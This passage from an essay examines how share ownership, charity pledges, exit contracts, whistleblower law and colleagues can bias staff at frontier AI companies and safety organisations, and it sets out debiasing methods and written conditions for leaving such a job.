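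Once employees are allowed to sell their shares, they still can't legally trade on knowledge of an unannounced delay or an alarming test result. One solution is a schedule, fixed in advance, that sets when to sell and how much. The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports* describes discussions at Anthropic, before the listing, about requiring such schedules for all staff. A schedule also protects an employee's judgement, because she no longer has to decide each quarter whether she believes in the company enough to keep her shares.

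### Why a pledge to charity can make the conflict worse

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity. Canelakes reports that the company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. According to one employee, early staff can have up to half their shares matched and later staff up to a quarter. The seven co-founders have separately said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, but Anthropic describes those pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

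A pledge reduces what an employee personally gains from a rising share price, but it can also give her a stronger reason to want one. Suppose an early employee with $40 million in shares pledges half, and Anthropic adds $60 million. She keeps $20 million, and $80 million goes to causes she cares about. At the earlier guess of $135,000 per microdoom, that money would avert about 590 microdooms, compared with 4.4 from the safety research in the worked case. The real figure must be far lower, because safety organisations couldn't find enough good people to hire at that price. But if she believes a figure close to 590, a safety measure that lowers the share price by 10 per cent will seem to her to add about 59 microdooms of risk, and she could oppose it for entirely unselfish reasons.

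The remedy is to move pledged shares to a charitable fund and have the fund sell them as soon as the rules allow. After the sale, the amount for charity no longer depends on how Anthropic does.

### Should safety staff refuse shares?

The commenter who questioned Carlsmith about his shares thought that someone who evaluates how a model should behave shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. An Anthropic employee who owns shares disagreed. The employee often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, had never noticed the share price affecting that, and thought the good the money could do was worth the risk. Someone else replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which seems right given how poorly people detect their own biases. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced.

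The commenters also disagreed about whether owning shares makes a warning more believable. It might inside the company, because an employee can tell her colleagues that a delay would cost her as much as it would cost them. Outside the company, many people already assume that companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, and they may take a shareholder's warning as advertising too.

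Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and went beyond biased judgement, since someone may see clearly that a pause would be best for the world and still not want to lose the money. He didn't want to turn the shares down, because he could donate some of the money and he valued security, the freedom to choose his later work and the chance to help his family. He decided to accept them for now and give them up if he later concluded that he should. He wasn't sure what the general rule should be. If safety staff gave up their shares and got nothing in return, their jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities work.

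A company could avoid that by paying safety staff the same amount in cash. Anthropic already wants its outside evaluators to own none of its shares, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trustees who can appoint most of its board are meant to be "financially disinterested". The same standard should probably apply to an employee who helps decide whether a model is safe to release. The case for cash is weaker for a researcher with no say in such decisions, who could sell her shares as they vest.

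The weak point in Carlsmith's plan is the timing, because money is easiest to refuse before you have it. By the time he reconsiders, the shares may be worth far more, and he will have spent months among people who kept theirs.

| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Taking cash instead of shares | Any stake in the share price | The salary, and the wish to keep the job |
| Selling on a fixed schedule | Most of the stake, once sales are allowed | Shares that haven't vested yet |
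| Pledging shares to charity | Personal gain from the pledged part | The wish to see the donation grow |
| Living on less than you earn | Fear of not being able to afford to leave | The wish to be richer |

Even people whose employer offers no choice about shares can use the last of these. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", when people stay longer than they think they should because leaving would cost too much. An engineer who earns $500,000 and could earn $150,000 at a nonprofit should avoid any mortgage that the smaller salary wouldn't cover. She should also keep a year's spending outside AI shares, which could collapse just when she wants to leave. Carlsmith intended to stay comfortable even if shares in Anthropic and the rest of the industry lost value, but he admitted that he already owned other shares tied to AI.

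Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months and so lost all the shares the company had promised him. He told Axios he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" its valuation. Nobody has reported what the shares were worth. Companies usually spread a grant of shares over several years, so most of his loss was probably future pay. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Axios points out that the researchers who had resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably kept shares that had already vested.

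### What OpenAI's exit contracts did

Until May 2024, OpenAI could use shares its staff had already earned to stop them from criticising it after they left. Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed this in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, and published company documents a few days later. The arrangement worked in four steps.

1. OpenAI gave staff units that entitled them to a share of its profits, and these vested over time.
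2. When someone left, OpenAI gave them an agreement to sign. It included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement term) and a promise not to reveal that the first promise existed.
3. If they didn't sign within 60 days, the company's rules let it cancel the units they had already earned.
4. OpenAI could also shut them out of share sales, which were the main way to turn the units into money.

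Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. The agreement's secrecy did as much damage as its ban on criticism, because a candidate who asked former staff about OpenAI and heard no complaints couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed.

Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units. Within a week of Piper's first article, the company promised that it never would. It removed the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless it bound both sides. That July, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

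Confidentiality terms still apply, and they now probably restrict staff more than non-disparagement terms do. A company needs them to protect its models from theft, but staff can struggle to tell what the terms cover. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

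### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect staff who report certain dangers to certain people. The law most specific to AI is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report a danger internally, and to update the person each month on their report. America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report suspected fraud against shareholders, became more important for Anthropic's staff when the company went public. Britain and the European Union have broader laws that cover many kinds of employer.

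| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff at frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | A specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company who can deal with it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed American companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor |
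| British whistleblowing law | Workers in Britain, including Google DeepMind's in London | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety | The employer or a regulator, and in limited cases the public |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers in the EU | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer or the authorities, and in limited cases the public |

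SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Its whistleblower protections have two important gaps. They may not cover a capabilities researcher who discovers a danger by chance, although California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports suspected illegality. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people to whom staff can report, so an employee who shared a concern with METR without permission would probably not be protected, even if METR understood the danger better than the attorney general's office did.

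Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee might have a case if a company told investors a model was safe when it knew otherwise. The law would be harder to use against a danger the company had openly disclosed, as Anthropic does in its warnings about AI. These laws also mostly help people by letting them sue after they have lost their jobs, so they are more useful to someone who can afford to wait for a court.

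People can get better protection by agreeing terms before they join a company, while it is still trying to hire them. Carlsmith negotiated over what he could publish. He needs Anthropic's approval to write publicly about his work there, but can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also decided that if he couldn't write as much as he wanted, that would be a strong reason to leave.

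A candidate who doesn't write in public should still ask to see the exit agreement before she signs the employment contract, and check that the company can't cancel vested shares or bar her from selling them. If the company refuses to show her the agreement, that is useful information about the company. She should also get a written answer on which outside researchers she may talk to, on what subjects, and with whose approval.

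### Colleagues

Some insiders think their colleagues bias them more than their shares do. The employee who defended owning shares said several other pressures were stronger, including a secure and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being among the few who know what is going on.

Hiring alone can fill a company with people who believe in it. 80,000 Hours warns that employees will tell candidates about the good the company does, and that most will be honest but have been selected for believing it. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to work at a company and half of them think it lowers catastrophic risk. If 40 per cent of that half would take a job there, but only 5 per cent of the others would, 89 per cent of the staff will think the company lowers risk. This would happen whether or not they were right, so a newcomer who finds that nine in ten of her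 colleagues approve of the company has learned almost nothing about whether it does lower risk.

People who work together also come to share assumptions, such as the distrust of OpenAI and China that Zarkesh described at Anthropic. Coxon told Axios that the distrust sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia". Everyone there may have heard the reasons for distrusting OpenAI many times but hardly ever heard OpenAI's side from somebody they respect.

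Concern for status can discourage staff from raising objections. If a researcher keeps raising the same objection, managers may stop inviting her to the meetings where they make decisions, and she then loses influence as well as standing. 80,000 Hours advises staff to choose carefully which disagreements to pursue and to do their main job very well, because people take criticism more seriously from a high performer. The advice is sensible, but a worried employee can always use it as a reason to wait until she is more senior.

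The best-known evidence on this kind of pressure comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched another. The answer was obvious, but when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about a third of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, got a similar result in Switzerland, and paying people for correct answers reduced their errors only from 33 to 25 per cent. In Asch's experiments, having one other person in the room who gave the right answer helped much more. It cut errors by about three-quarters.

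The participants in these experiments had known the people around them for only minutes, and many probably said something they didn't believe. So the experiments don't show that colleagues change people's minds about catastrophic risk, or that they do so more than money does. Nobody has compared the two influences at an AI company. Staff who own shares also have a reason to favour the view that shares hardly affect their judgment. Even if colleagues have more influence, that is no reason to ignore money, especially since all the colleagues own shares too.

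Asch's finding about a single ally suggests a simple safeguard. 80,000 Hours tells people at AI companies to keep friends outside, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on the company. Friends who work in other fields may not be enough, because they can't tell a good argument about AI from a bad one. An employee should have at least one adviser who knows the subject, owns no shares in the company and doubts that she should be working there. She can't tell this person anything confidential, but she can explain why she still thinks the job is worth doing and see whether her reasons convince someone outside the company.

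She can also write down what she believes before she starts, as Carlsmith had done in years of published essays. He didn't promise to keep those beliefs, since his new colleagues might have good arguments. But a written record lets her see which views have changed and ask whether an argument changed them.

### The same pressures on safety organisations

People who leave the AI companies may still depend on money tied to them. The largest funder of AI safety work has long been Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when Carlsmith worked there. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to several causes, including AI safety. Its money comes from a couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic. They moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025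 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally.

Some of these ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Daniela Amodei owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours. When Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky.

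The head of a nonprofit that gets most of its income from one funder will naturally hesitate before publishing something that embarrasses the funder's friends, even if the funder never threatens anyone. There is little public evidence of anyone suppressing criticism for this reason, and some evidence against it. The Center for AI Safety has received several million dollars from the same funder, and still organised the statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". But if an organisation quietly dropped a critical report, outsiders would probably never know.

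The problem may soon get much bigger. Canelakes cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. The total is over nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. If only 2 per cent went to AI safety, that would be $1.5 billion, and many of the organisations that are supposed to check Anthropic would depend on its present and former staff for money. Although these donors might well want honest criticism, their money would have come from the company under examination.

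Someone considering a job at a safety organisation should ask what share of its budget comes from people with ties to an AI developer, and whether it could survive without that money. The organisation is less exposed to pressure from funders if its grants last several years and if funders can't see its reports before the public does. She can also ask when it last published something its main funder disliked.

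### What reduces bias

Simply trying to be fair does little good. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better done, and asking them to be as objective as possible made no difference. The bias disappeared when the psychologists told people to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

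An employee can do this by imagining that a different company made the decision. If Anthropic weakens a safety policy, for example, an employee there can ask what she would have thought if OpenAI had made the same change for the same reasons.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a related method in *Creating Convergence*, using the lawsuit over the injured motorcyclist. Before negotiating, some students had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Teaching students about the bias beforehand had not worked, since they assumed that it affected the other side, and neither had having them write an essay in favour of the opponent.

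The list should be short. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more certain that it was inevitable, apparently because ten were hard to find. Thinking of two didn't have this effect.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the most common safeguard and one of the least reliable. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they were paid more for accurate estimates, about $20 when they were paid more for high estimates and kept this secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised allowed for the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration,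 so their estimates were higher than they would have been without it.

Cain and colleagues think advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned people about a conflict of interest, and may also exaggerate to offset how much they expect people to discount their advice. An essay that opens by admitting that its author owns shares in an AI company could have the same problem, and readers have no way to know how much to discount it. Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict altogether. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often avoided them so they would have nothing to disclose. A rule that safety staff must publish their shareholdings might therefore help mainly by persuading some of them to sell.

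Asking an outsider helps with a different error, which is optimism about how long one's own work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. People predicting how long someone else would take on a task tended to guess too long. An outsider's estimate is therefore a check on an employee's own and shouldn't simply replace it, since the outsider may be wrong in the other direction.

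Writing predictions down guards against misremembering them. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) had students estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to things they thought had happened. Likewise, an employee who joined expecting the company to delay dangerous models may, if it doesn't, remember never having expected much.

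*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviews large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But it stopped researchers from choosing a measure of success after seeing the results, which someone judging her own job can still do.

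The closest evidence on when to quit comes from *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), which tested ways to stop people putting more money into a failing product they had chosen themselves. It helped to set in advance a minimum result below which they would change course. That was a business exercise for students, and nobody has tested any of these methods on people deciding over several years whether to leave an AI company. But the methods take only a few hours, so even a small benefit would make them worth using.

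### Conditions for leaving

Someone about to join a frontier company can put these methods together on a page or two.

1. Before signing the contract, write down your estimate, the job you are comparing this one with, and your reasons for joining.
2. Write down what would make you leave. Each condition should be something another person could check, with a date if possible.
3. Fix the review dates for the next two years, and don't put any of them just before a large block of shares vests.
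4. Give copies to two people outside the company, at least one of whom thinks you may be making a mistake.
5. At each review, check the conditions first. Then redo the estimate, and have one of the outsiders redo it without seeing your figures.
6. If you loosen a condition, record the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason, and send the record to the outsiders.

It's important to check the conditions first, because it's easy to adjust an estimate until it seems to justify staying. The record matters because conditions sometimes should change, and it lets people see what changed. When Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause by revising the policy that contained it, outsiders could compare the versions and argue about whether the change was justified.

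Suppose the researcher in the worked case asks more questions and learns that she would avert 1 microdoom at the nonprofit instead of 2. The company job is now 0.8 microdooms better. She starts there in January 2027, with shares that vest a little each month, and reviews the decision in July.

| What would make her leave | What she finds in July |
|---|---|
| She spends less than 60 per cent of her time on safety research over six months | She has spent 50 per cent. The rest went on making the product more reliable |
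| The training team hasn't changed anything because of her team's findings | It changed one training method in April |
| The company releases a model despite her team's written objection and doesn't publish its reasons | This hasn't happened |
| The company drops a published safety commitment without putting in its place something outsiders can check | It rewrote one. An outside adviser thinks the new version is weaker but can still be checked |

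She has met the first condition for leaving, but her new estimate makes this easy to ignore. With half as much safety research, her safety gain falls from 4.4 microdooms to 2.2. She leaves her speed-up at 1.2, and the job still beats the nonprofit by 0.2. Her adviser thinks that work on the product has doubled her speed-up to 2.4, and gets −0.2. Both figures are too close to zero to settle anything, but the condition was about how she spent her time, which neither of them disputes.

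Her manager promises in writing that the product work will end in September. That is a fair reason to wait, so she changes the condition to 60 per cent in October, with no further extension, and sends the change to her advisers. She also asks the nonprofit whether it is still hiring. In October the figure is 55 per cent, and she is tempted to lower the threshold to 50. She would then be loosening the same condition for the second time, which is the clearest sign that the procedure is failing. She should move to a different team or leave.

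Other signs are easier to miss:

- She postpones a review because work is busy.
- Her reasons for staying are no longer the reasons she wrote down for joining.
- She has stopped talking to the more sceptical adviser, or replaced that person with a colleague.
- Her conditions describe only things that would never happen, such as the company announcing that it no longer cares about safety.
- Her estimate goes up at every review.

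The last sign matters because an unbiased estimate should be about as likely to fall as to rise. If she could predict that next year's evidence would favour the company, she should raise her estimate today. Six rises in a row would happen by chance only about one time in 64.

Someone at a safety organisation can write the same kind of page. She might decide to leave if her employer softens a report after a funder or developer complains, or if nobody at a company or in government uses its work for a year. She should also write down what would persuade her that a job at a frontier company would do more good, since her friends and funders may make that just as hard to admit.
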